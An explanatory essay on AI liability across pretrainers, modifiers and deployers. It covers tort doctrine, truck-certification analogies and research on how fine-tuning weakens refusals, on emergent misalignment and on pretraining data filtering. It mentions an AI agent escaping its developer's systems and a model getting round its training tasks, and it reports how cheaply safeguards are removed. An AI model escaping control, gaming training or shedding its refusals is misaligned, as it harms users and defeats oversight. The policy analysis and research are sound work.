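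Supporters of strict liability answer that negligence law overlooks the most important decision, which is whether to build or release the model at all. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development with other activities that endanger people even when those responsible are careful. In later work that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that a negligence court looks for a precaution the defendant should have taken, so the victim gets nothing if no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider whether to go ahead with the model. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. An AI company that told a jury it could neither predict nor prevent its model's behaviour would risk punitive damages.

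### How far a model is like a tiger

Weil and Solove both compare AI to a tiger. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, its keeper has to pay, even if the cage was well built. This is because the keeper chose to bring an unusual danger into the neighbourhood and controls the cage, while the neighbours can do little to protect themselves. The comparison works best when a company's own agent escapes from that company's systems, as OpenAI's did.

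The comparison with keeping a tiger works less well once the company has given the model away. Somebody who bred a tiger and sold it years ago is no longer its keeper, so the comparison would put liability on whoever runs the model now, which in a chain of companies is the deployer or its host. A supporter of pretrainer liability could answer that a publisher of open weights gives unlimited copies to strangers, unlike a breeder who sells one animal to one buyer, and so might reasonably expect to be sued along with whoever runs the model.

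A tiger also has few uses that would justify keeping it at home, whereas a model may use much the same abilities to write emails for a florist and for a criminal spreading malware. Ramakrishnan describes a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. It is hard to see teaching as an abnormally dangerous activity, even though it made the theft possible.

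Defenders of strict liability can limit it to dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. That would protect the programming tutor, but courts would then have to decide which capabilities count. Ramakrishnan compares three models: one that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, and one that finds flaws in simple code. These differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause. A court deciding how much risk is too much would be asking nearly the same question as in a negligence case.

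Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an activity in common usage can't count as abnormally dangerous. Chatbot use is plainly common, but few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the doctrine might still apply to pretrainers. Ramakrishnan expects that argument to become harder to make as more developers produce models with dangerous capabilities.

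### The case for making the modifier and deployer pay

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) begins by asking who could still have changed the outcome. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command does nothing unless someone has connected the model to the database and given it permission. Whoever builds the product also decides whether a person must approve the command first and whether anyone can undo it.

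Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, and applies the same reasoning there. A person who runs a fraudulent site on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, and the Drupal project isn't responsible just because it wrote the code. But the project controls how it handles security flaws, so it answers for fixing them and warning site owners. In AI, Buytaert would hold model developers responsible for training, testing and the decision to release. Sites that distribute models would answer for information about where a file came from and whether it is intact, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

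The law on drink-driving works similarly. American states set an alcohol limit for drivers and can revoke a bar's licence. In many states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can also be liable if the customer then causes a crash. Manufacturers have to certify that their cars meet safety standards, but the manufacturer of a sound car isn't responsible for a drunk driver. Buytaert wants similar layers of rules for AI, each aimed at the person or company that controls a particular decision.

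Buytaert would stop a release only in rare cases. Doing so would require clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other existing tools, and that stopping it would meaningfully reduce the danger, not just move it to another country. Catastrophic harm means mass casualties or something comparable, so fraud and ordinary product failures would not qualify. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this level, but thought one eventually would.

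The main difficulty for this approach is that nobody can recall open weights. Buytaert accepts that the release of a truly dangerous model could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control over it, which is why there is a test for blocking a release. For lesser harms, the argument is that a company further down the chain can still step in. This is true of a deleted database but less true of a lost safeguard, because a modifier may not know that the safeguard is gone.

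A stronger version of the same answer would exempt pretrainers entirely. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur whom Ramakrishnan cites, thinks liability should apply only to products designed for particular customers' needs, not to the base models underneath. Defenders of open source have a practical argument for this exemption. A supplier that may have to pay for its customers' mistakes can normally supervise them or charge the risky ones more. A publisher of open weights can do neither, and free downloads bring in no money to cover its users' accidents. If it had to pay anyway, it could afford to publish only models unlikely to hurt anyone.

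But the publisher chose to release the model in a way that left it without control, and a company shouldn't escape responsibility by making itself unable to act. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open models to the same standards as proprietary ones, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability but calls a complete exemption indefensible, and would let victims sue a pretrainer that was careless about a release.

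*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers for themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Google develops its own models, so the case doesn't settle whether a deployer is liable when it bought the model from another company. But the court's reasoning depends on who offers the answers to the public, not on who trained the model, so it would probably apply to such a deployer too.

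### One injury and three companies

Suppose company A publishes the weights of a model it has trained to refuse dangerous requests. Company B fine-tunes the model on thousands of friendly customer-service conversations, which weakens the refusals without anybody at B noticing. Company C, a chain of hardware shops, uses B's version as an assistant on its website. A customer asks the assistant how to make a drain cleaner stronger. A's model would have refused, but B's version suggests a mixture that gives off poisonous gas, and the customer ends up in hospital.

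If A is strictly liable, the customer only has to show that the assistant ran on A's model and that its answer caused the injury. A can probably pay. It would have good reason to leave dangerous recipes out of its pretraining data, to look for ways to make refusals survive fine-tuning, and to warn modifiers that fine-tuning may remove the existing refusals. B and C would have much less reason to take precautions, unless A could recover money from them afterwards.

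However, the customer would need a very broad version of strict liability. Porcaro's rule would make C and whoever hosts the model for it liable, but not A. A rule limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities probably wouldn't cover advice about drain cleaner. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil is more concerned with harm to outsiders than with how AI companies serve their own customers. A neighbour who breathed in the gas would be closer to the kind of victim Weil has in mind.

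If only B and C are liable, the customer can start with C, whose name is on the website. In a negligence case, the customer might argue that C should have limited the assistant to questions about products and orders, or that B should have checked the refusals by giving the model the same dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning and comparing the answers. But if B ran a sensible test that missed the problem, and C reasonably relied on it, the customer may get nothing. A legislature could avoid that result by making C strictly liable. Either way, A would have little reason to improve its model's refusals beyond protecting its reputation and attracting users who care about them.

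Which company the law should push to act depends on how much each company's precautions cost and how well they work. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 businesses fine-tune A's model, and each has a 1% chance of causing one injury that costs $500,000. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × $500,000, or $5 million. A can spend $1 million on more robust refusals, which would prevent 30% of the injuries. Each business can spend $2,000 on a test that would cut its own chance of causing an injury by 80%. Suppose also that the two measures work independently.

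| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Expected harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| A makes its refusals sturdier | $1 million | $3.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Every modifier tests again | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Both | $3 million | $0.7 million | $3.7 million |

The total cost is lowest when the modifiers test and A does nothing more. If the modifiers are liable, each faces an expected loss of $5,000 and runs the test, because spending $2,000 on it reduces that loss by $4,000. If A alone is liable, the modifiers have no financial reason to test. A pays for sturdier refusals because that cuts its own bill from $5 million to $4.5 million, but the total cost is then $1.5 million higher than if the modifiers had tested.

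This result depends on the cost of the test. If it cost $5,000, no modifier would run it, and making A liable would give the better result. Making modifiers liable would also achieve little if they didn't know that fine-tuning weakens refusals or couldn't afford to pay a claim.

### The effect on open models

A could avoid most of this bill by not publishing its next model, and Kahn lists less open-source development as a possible downside of strict liability. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) write that openness brings in start-ups and researchers and makes independent oversight possible, though it can also save a country's adversaries years of work and billions of dollars. Ramakrishnan notes that research into how models work internally generally requires access to the weights. Having fewer open models would also hurt defenders against cyberattacks, such as Hugging Face, which relied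 on one in July.

According to Buytaert, more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied supporting a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He favoured mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Strict liability would be less targeted than such tests, since a publisher would have to pay for harm even if its model had passed every test.

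The loss would probably fall mostly on models from companies that American courts can reach. A developer in Beijing with no American assets could keep publishing models for its customers in San Francisco to download. American businesses might then depend even more on Chinese base models whose developers couldn't be made to pay for harm.

Strict liability could also make open release *more* attractive in some cases. Ramakrishnan points out that the victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show which open model the attacker used, whereas a hosted service can keep logs. A company might therefore expect fewer successful claims if it publishes the weights. In a negligence case, choosing the riskier form of release without a good reason would count against the company, but under strict liability that choice doesn't affect whether it has to pay. So the rule might discourage open models for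 products like the hardware shop's assistant, where tracing an injury is fairly easy, but do much less about anonymous attacks.

### Why pretrainers might move into their customers' businesses

A company that has to pay for other people's mistakes will want some control over what those people do. If A keeps its weights private and offers fine-tuning as a service, it can run the $2,000 test on every customer's version itself. This cuts its total cost from $4.5 million to $3 million, which gives it a reason to host the model instead of publishing it. A can also reject B's training data, charge riskier customers more, or require C to keep a filter in place. Or it could sell its own customer-service assistant, which would give it the revenue as well as the control.

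Another possible downside, according to Kahn, is that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. That would undo much of what the competition scholars want, and after OpenAI's slow response in July, it is uncertain how much safer it would make anyone. A pretrainer could cut off a rival and say, perhaps truthfully, that it couldn't afford to pay for the rival's accidents. Anthropic gave other reasons when it cut off Windsurf, but under strict liability it could have given this one too.

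Some customers might be unable to find a supplier. Ramakrishnan expects liability to affect which markets developers enter, and suggests that chatbots for the public carry more risk than equally profitable services for businesses, because some users will have mental-health problems. A pretrainer liable for all downstream harm might refuse to supply a start-up that wanted to build a counselling service, even if the start-up had better plans for looking after its users than the pretrainer did.

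Making modifiers and deployers liable could favour large companies too, though less directly. A small modifier might look for a supplier that promises to cover its losses, and only a rich pretrainer can make that promise credibly. A large deployer might prefer to train its own model to avoid paying for flaws it couldn't inspect. Cursor moved towards training its own model, though for other reasons.

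Strict liability for pretrainers would also be hard to combine with structural separation. A pretrainer would have to pay for harm that arose in a deployer's business, which it might be forbidden to own. A legislature that wanted both would probably have to let pretrainers inspect their customers and cut them off, which open-access rules are meant to limit, or make the customers bear part of the cost.

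## Proposals to divide responsibility along the chain

A legislature could also give each company in the chain duties that match what it can do. The pretrainer would test the base model and explain its limits, and the companies that change or deploy the model would answer for their own work. The proposals differ over how to divide these duties and who must act when a fault is not clearly the responsibility of one company or another.

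### Starting with the pretrainer

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, compare the main options in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. Their paper covers anyone who changes another company's model, including by building software around it so that it can act as an agent.

A company that modifies a model can raise risk by weakening its safeguards, on purpose or by accident, or by making it more capable. For example, making a model better at finding software flaws can help thieves as well as security firms. Such improvements can be cheap. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which most of the techniques examined improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. So a pretrainer's safety tests may be out of date soon after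 release. Williams and colleagues concede that there were surprisingly few proven cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to show that the modification caused the harm.

| Option | What it could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on modifiers | Register, update the model's documentation, test it again, report incidents | There are thousands of them, many are small, and they may know little about the base model |
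| Duties on pretrainers | Test how changes could raise risk, vet customers, monitor or limit fine-tuning, leave a safety margin | Many of these controls are impractical for open weights, and a regulator may have no power over the modifier |
| Guidance and clearer tort law | Voluntary good practice, and clearer rules on what modifiers owe to people they injure | Companies can ignore guidance, and lawsuits are slow and come after the harm |

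Williams and colleagues would publish guidance first. When a government regulates pretrainers, it should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to guard against the most dangerous changes where they can. Pretrainers generally have the money and staff to do this, and several already do some of it. But a pretrainer under too much pressure might forbid all modification or keep its customers' chat logs for long periods. It might also set up a subsidiary to do training that the law bars only the parent from doing.

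Under this proposal, modifiers would take on duties only if harm continued and the base model was one the law already regulates. The modifier must also have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or have some other reason to think the risk had become unacceptable. A warning from the pretrainer or the use of a large amount of computing could be such a reason. These modifiers would register and then show that their changes were safe or that they had dealt with the added risk.

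This test would probably miss company B, whose friendly customer-service conversations weakened a model's refusals without anyone noticing. B would have had no duty to check for this unless company A, the pretrainer, had warned it. Cursor would be easier to catch. The paper suggests that the threshold for modifiers could start at perhaps 10% of the compute at which a base model becomes regulated. If Cursor used three times Kimi's compute on Composer 2, as Robinson's estimate implies, it would have used 30 times that threshold even if Kimi had only just been large enough to regulate. The case for waiting is largely that it spares small companies, so it is much weaker for a modifier of that size.

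Other industries put duties on companies that modify a product. A company fitting new wingtips to a certified aircraft must test how they affect the whole aircraft and obtain a supplemental certificate. Regulators require much less for minor changes but may require a new certificate for a fundamental redesign. European and British drug regulators accept a notice for small changes to a medicine but must approve major ones in advance. This approach would be harder to apply to AI because a short, cheap round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger.

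Suppliers in other industries also have legal duties. In the EU, a company selling chemicals that could be used to make a bomb has to check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. American makers of food additives have to give directions for safe use. EU food businesses must record whom they bought from and whom they sold to, so that inspectors can trace a contaminated ingredient back to its source and forward to its buyers. A pretrainer that publishes its weights can't check who downloads them, but it can give directions for safe use, and those who modify the model can record where it came from.

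### Liability for the layer a company controls

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did. A public register would list which company holds each layer, and the law could then make that company liable for failures in it. A start-up would not be responsible for a base model it can't control just because it owns the finished product.

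The register would have shown who supplied Composer 2's base model without anyone inspecting Cursor's traffic. The liability rule works well when one company clearly caused the failure, such as a deployer that switches off a filter. It works less well for the hardware shop's assistant, because A's refusals were fragile and B's data broke them. A can truthfully say that its model refused properly when it was released, and B that its data was harmless.

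*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) would instead divide responsibility according to what each company set out to do and what harm it should have foreseen. If a later company strips out the safeguards, the pretrainer's share falls and the deployer's or user's share rises. This approach fits the hardware shop case better. A could have foreseen that fine-tuning would weaken the refusals, and B could have checked them, so both would pay something, though someone would still have to prove how much.

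### A Superfund rule for AI

For chains with many contributors, Hilbert suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted land. Several companies may have dumped waste at the same site, and years later it can be hard to tell how much damage each one did. As Hilbert describes the law, each contributor is liable for its share, and a company that thinks it owes less has to prove it.

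Under such a rule, the companies would have to explain what fine-tuning did to the model, since they have the records, and the customer who breathed in the gas would not have to work it out. If B had tested the refusals before and after its training, it could use the results to argue for a smaller share of the responsibility, but without tests it would have little evidence. The rule would therefore encourage companies to test and keep records before anyone was hurt, though it might also favour the company with the best records over the one that did the least damage.

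Hilbert describes the idea in one sentence and doesn't say what each company owes before any of them has proved its share. Suppose the injury costs $500,000, A proves that its share is 20%, B proves 30%, and C, the chain of shops, has gone bankrupt. If A and B pay only their own shares, the customer gets $250,000. Under joint and several liability, they would also have to cover C's half. Hilbert accepts joint and several liability where nobody can separate the contributions, which may often be the case when one company's training has altered another's.

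Hilbert also uses the American vaccine fund as a model. A tax on every dose pays for it, and about 60% of its awards are settlements that do not determine whether the vaccine caused the harm. A similar fund could pay people harmed by AI when nobody can trace the cause. However, a flat tax would charge careful and careless companies the same, so it would do little to prevent harm. Hilbert would keep liability for fault alongside such a fund.

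### How American law handles trucks built in stages

All these schemes would work better if each company told the next one what it could safely rely on. American vehicle law has required this for decades. A manufacturer such as Ford or General Motors often sells a cab on a bare frame, which another company turns into a tow truck or dump truck. The finished truck has to meet federal safety standards even though no single company built it.

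The Code of Federal Regulations' *Vehicles Manufactured in Two or More Stages* requires the first maker to supply a document with each unfinished vehicle. The document gives the maker's name and address, the weight the finished vehicle is designed for, and the types of vehicle the unfinished one can become. It also states what the maker promises under each safety standard. For some standards, the maker promises that the finished truck will comply as long as nobody alters certain parts, such as the windscreen wipers. For others, it adds further conditions. The air brakes, for example, will comply if nobody alters them, the load on each axle stays within its limit, and the loaded truck's centre of gravity is no more than nine feet above the ground. The maker can also decline to promise anything where its own parts don't determine whether the finished vehicle complies. The maker of a frame sold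 without a cab, for instance, can't know how well the driver would survive a crash.

The first maker certifies that the document is accurate and that later companies can rely on it. If the next company's work makes any of it untrue, that company must add a certified correction before passing the document on. The U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* requires each later company to certify, for every standard, either that it followed the document or that it takes responsibility itself. Navistar's *Incomplete Vehicle Document* (2021) for a Silverado truck is ten pages long and, according to its first page, must stay with the vehicle until somebody certifies the finished truck.

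Companies at both ends of the industry disliked parts of these rules. The Federal Register's *Vehicles Built in Two or More Stages* (2005) records that two truck makers, International and Freightliner, objected to answering for later work because they couldn't list everything another company might do. Small finishing companies complained that they couldn't afford to crash-test a truck they might build only once. In 1990 a federal appeals court agreed that one crash standard was impracticable for finishers that had no promise from the first maker to rely on.

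Small companies can now apply for temporary exemptions from standards that depend on such tests. According to NHTSA's *Vehicles Built in Two or More Stages* (2006), a notice from the American vehicle-safety regulator, an applicant must say whether it could have used a different unfinished vehicle whose document covered the planned work. A similar condition for AI would encourage small companies to choose well-documented base models to modify.

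### The same document for a base model

A pretrainer could make the same three kinds of statement. The figures for the model below are invented.

| Kind of statement | Truck | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| True unless someone alters certain parts | The wipers will comply if nobody changes them | The model refuses 98% of the requests in a named weapons test if nobody trains it further |
| True under certain conditions | The air brakes will comply within limits on weight and height | The model still refuses 95% after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples, if none involve listed topics and the modifier mixes in the pretrainer's safety examples |
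| No promise | Crash protection, for a frame without a cab | Whether an agent built on the model will ask before deleting files |

The document should also describe what the pretrainer left out of the training data and how it searched for backdoors.

B could then compare its customer-service data with the conditions. If the data met them and the refusals still failed, A should answer for its incorrect promise. If B wanted to use 50,000 examples, it would have to test the refusals itself or accept responsibility for them. Either way, it would then have to tell C what had changed. The companies would have agreed in writing on most questions of responsibility before anyone was hurt.

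The conditional promises would be the most useful to modifiers and the hardest to write. A truck maker can calculate how its brakes will perform under a heavier load, but a pretrainer would have to fine-tune its model in many different ways and test each version. Even then, a modifier might find harmless-looking data that made the model stop refusing harmful requests. After deep changes, a modifier could rely on even fewer of the promises. A new body bolted to a truck doesn't affect the wipers, but Cursor's training updated every parameter in Kimi, so Cursor would have had to take responsibility for nearly everything. The document would be most useful to companies that deploy a model unchanged or fine-tune it lightly.

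A pretrainer could also refuse to promise anything. NHTSA decided not to require that a first maker's conditions be reasonable, partly because it expected market forces to keep them reasonable. A truck maker that promises too little may lose paying customers, but that pressure is weaker for a company that gives its weights away. European law has a similar gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the first provider of an AI system can avoid a duty to help later companies by clearly ruling out high-risk adaptations.

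### When a shared duty becomes nobody's

The main objection to all these proposals is that each company may leave a shared duty to somebody else. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that this is likely because developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, deployers know the use but often have less technical skill, and nobody controls the whole chain. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) finds that copyright rules and policies for AI already spread duties across several parties without consistently specifying what happens if one fails to do its part. In one economic model, a weak safety rule aimed only at the modifier can make the finished product less safe.

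The truck industry had this problem with recalls. According to the Federal Register, NHTSA worried that dangerous trucks would stay on the road while their makers were "squabbling over responsibility". It considered settling each dispute itself but dropped the idea after strong opposition. It kept the default rule that the company that finished the truck has to make sure the recall happens, whoever caused the fault, and the companies can argue about the cost afterwards. In practice, the first maker nearly always runs the recall when the fault is its own.

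A similar default for AI would require the deployer to withdraw a dangerous product at once, even if it blamed the base model. The hardware shop could switch off its assistant without understanding what had gone wrong, but it couldn't repair the model, so A or B would need a separate duty to investigate and supply a fix. That second duty would matter a great deal to a company like DoorDash, which might need six months to replace one of its models.

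A default rule about which company acts first doesn't have to decide which one finally pays. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's work on accidents to argue that when several companies can each reduce a risk, any company that the law exempts is likely to spend too little on reducing it. This is a good reason not to resolve the confusion by making one company liable for everything. The paper also reports that no country has yet deliberately allocated this liability for AI agents, so the evidence has to come from other industries. NHTSA cited the many multi-stage vehicles on sale as a sign that its system was workable. This is encouraging evidence that finishing companies can comply, but it doesn't show that their trucks are safer than they would be under another rule.

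The truck rules also have a loophole that would be much larger for AI. Some businesses avoided certifying their work by altering vehicles only after customers had taken possession of them. NHTSA could fine these businesses for knowingly disabling safety equipment, but it couldn't make them recall the vehicles. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can retrain it at any time, so an AI rule would have to apply after every significant round of training, not just before the first sale.

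## What survives further training: safeguards and hidden flaws

A pretrainer can only make promises about the parts of a model that survive further training. Researchers have tested many models and found that further training easily removes refusals, while knowledge and some hidden flaws can persist through a good deal of it.

### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They wrote 330 requests that the companies' usage policies forbid, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers scored 5 on 1.8% of the requests. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, that figure rose to 88.8%.

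Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. This data weakened the models' refusals even though it wasn't meant to, but less than the harmful examples did. With Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-scoring answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. (It started higher than 1.8% because this test used different standing instructions.) The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others, so a modifier that checked only for weapons advice could miss much of the damage.

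Adding 500 examples of proper refusals to the Alpaca data lowered the rate to 19.7%, still more than three times its starting level. Adding 1,000 did no better.

Stanford HAI's policy brief on this work, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), argued that a fine-tuning API makes a closed model nearly as risky as an open one. That is true only if the owner hands over the tuned model without checking it.

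Both of those models are now old, but newer ones show similar losses.

| Model | Further training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions (Alpaca) | Answers with the worst harm score | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | General instructions (Alpaca) | Answers with the worst harm score | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8,000 patient-doctor consultations | Harmful requests refused | 87.0% | 57.5% |
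| Qwen3-8B | Medical data | Safety score in medical conversations | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | Medical data | Safety score in medical conversations | 6.40 | 4.85 |

The Llama-3.2 figures come from *SafeTune* (2026) and are the closest to the case of company B and its customer-service conversations. The fine-tuned model was a helpful medical assistant, and its score on a test of medical knowledge fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%. But it failed to refuse 42.5% of harmful requests, up from 13%. A company that tested only how well the assistant did its job would have missed this increase.

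The Qwen3 figures come from *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese. The larger model lost more than the smaller one, so a larger base model may not protect a modifier.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often, and the average difference could be due to chance. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the Llama models they were built on, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe than their counterparts. The small version of Google's MedGemma was also less safe, but the large version was safer. The effect depends on the data and the method and has to be measured, so a court shouldn't assume that fine-tuning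 damaged a model just because it took place.

At the other extreme, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the rate of harmful answers from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers had selected those recordings from larger collections, so an ordinary customer's data would probably raise the rate less.

### Why refusals are fragile, and what a modifier can do

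*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations for why later training can easily disturb the effects of refusal training. Refusal training seems to act mostly on the first few tokens of an answer and on a small part of the network. It is also brief compared with pretraining, and a model tends to drift back towards what it learned there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, describes safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model.

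If this is right, the hardware shop's assistant learned during A's pretraining which household chemicals react dangerously, and A's refusal training only hid that knowledge until B's training on friendly conversations exposed it.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-meaning developers don't know they are deploying a model with weaker safeguards. Ignorance was a fair excuse in 2023, but it becomes less so as the evidence accumulates, and a professional who modifies models would struggle to use it in late 2026.

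Comparing two safety scores can also mislead. Fraser and colleagues found that scores varied surprisingly even with trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can make a model produce incoherent text, which automated judges don't score reliably, so such a model may look safe. B would therefore need to repeat its test several times, check that the model still does its job, and have someone read a sample of the answers. This costs more than a single automated run, though probably not much more for a company that can already fine-tune a model.

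Weakened safeguards can also be repaired. *SafeTune* tested methods that adjust the tuned model's weights back towards the safer original. One took about three seconds and raised refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%, with almost no loss of medical knowledge. At full strength, the same method cut refusals to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%, so a modifier has to test the model again after a repair.

It would be risky for a pretrainer to promise that refusals will survive fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples, since 8,000 medical consultations were enough to cut Llama-3.2's refusals by a third. The pretrainer also cannot test every version itself, because there are too many. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 publicly listed models derived from four small base models. People who want the refusals gone have already published thousands of models without them, according to *Open Technical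 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A lost refusal matters only when somebody asks for something harmful. Fine-tuning can also make a model volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

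Betley and colleagues ran two comparisons that help to explain this effect. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a security lesson. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the change, which seems to depend on the examples showing an assistant secretly giving its user something harmful.

The models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests. A modifier that checked refusals before and after training, as B should have done, could get a good result and still release a model that gives dangerous advice to people who didn't ask for it. It would also have to test the model with ordinary questions.

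This seems unlikely to happen by accident and go unnoticed. A company might fine-tune a model on its own old code without knowing how many security holes the code contains. But one follow-up study that Betley and colleagues describe found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and few companies' code is that bad. Most of the experiments also used examples written by another AI model. When researchers trained a model on real human mistakes, it misbehaved broadly but also became incoherent, which a modifier would probably notice.

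Reinforcement learning may be a more realistic route to emergent misalignment. Another follow-up found it in models trained on examples of cheating at a task. Cursor caught Composer 2.5 getting round its training tasks. That doesn't mean the model behaved badly elsewhere, but it is a good reason to run a wider test.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the popular idea that such a model has taken on an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The closer a question was, the worse the model answered it after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Betley and colleagues had similarly noticed that the insecure-code models misbehaved more when the question asked for an answer in the form of code.

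If distance from the training data predicts where a model will misbehave, a modifier can concentrate its tests there instead of searching everywhere. But a short list of standard questions may then miss the problem, because those questions may be far from what the modifier trained on.

The pretrainer still bears some responsibility. Betley and colleagues found the same effect in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that had been through pretraining but no safety training, so the weakness doesn't come only from the way companies do post-training. They measured a higher rate in that version, though they warn that the comparison is rough. The model was already prone to the misbehaviour, but the modifier supplies the data that triggers it. Only the modifier has chosen that data and can test the result, so it is much better placed than the pretrainer to prevent the harm.

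### Filtering what the model learns in the first place

A pretrainer can try to avoid the problem by leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal if it later stops refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. For safety, it used a harmless stand-in, a public test of specialist biology knowledge that overlaps with the dangerous knowledge.

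O'Brien and colleagues first used a program to clear documents containing fewer than two terms from a list. This cleared more than 90% of the documents and took almost no computing. A small AI model then selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. The filtered models did much worse on the specialist biology and about as well on everything else.

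The safeguard also survived ordinary fine-tuning. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject. A rival method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining quickly stopped working under the same training. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as models protected after pretraining could withstand.

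In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material from the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and found that filtering worked better as the models grew. Removing whole documents left the largest model about as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. Removing individual words and phrases lowered that fraction to one seven-thousandth. Filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, which answers a common worry that a model has to understand a danger to refuse it.

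Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and, at regular intervals during pretraining, also trained the model to predict some of those documents *badly*. To match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text, a model with about a billion parameters trained this way needed 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size.

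### How much protection filtering gives

The multiples are large, but the absolute amounts of fine-tuning are small. Glarou and Jaggi's 20-fold improvement is an increase from 0.1 million tokens to 2.1 million. By their rule of about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, the larger figure is roughly 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The suppressed model also remained worse than the filtered one on medical questions throughout the test, so catching up at predicting text didn't restore everything it had lost.

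In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of reversing data filtering. Working partly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, regained the lost ability after about $80 of computing. The researchers also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

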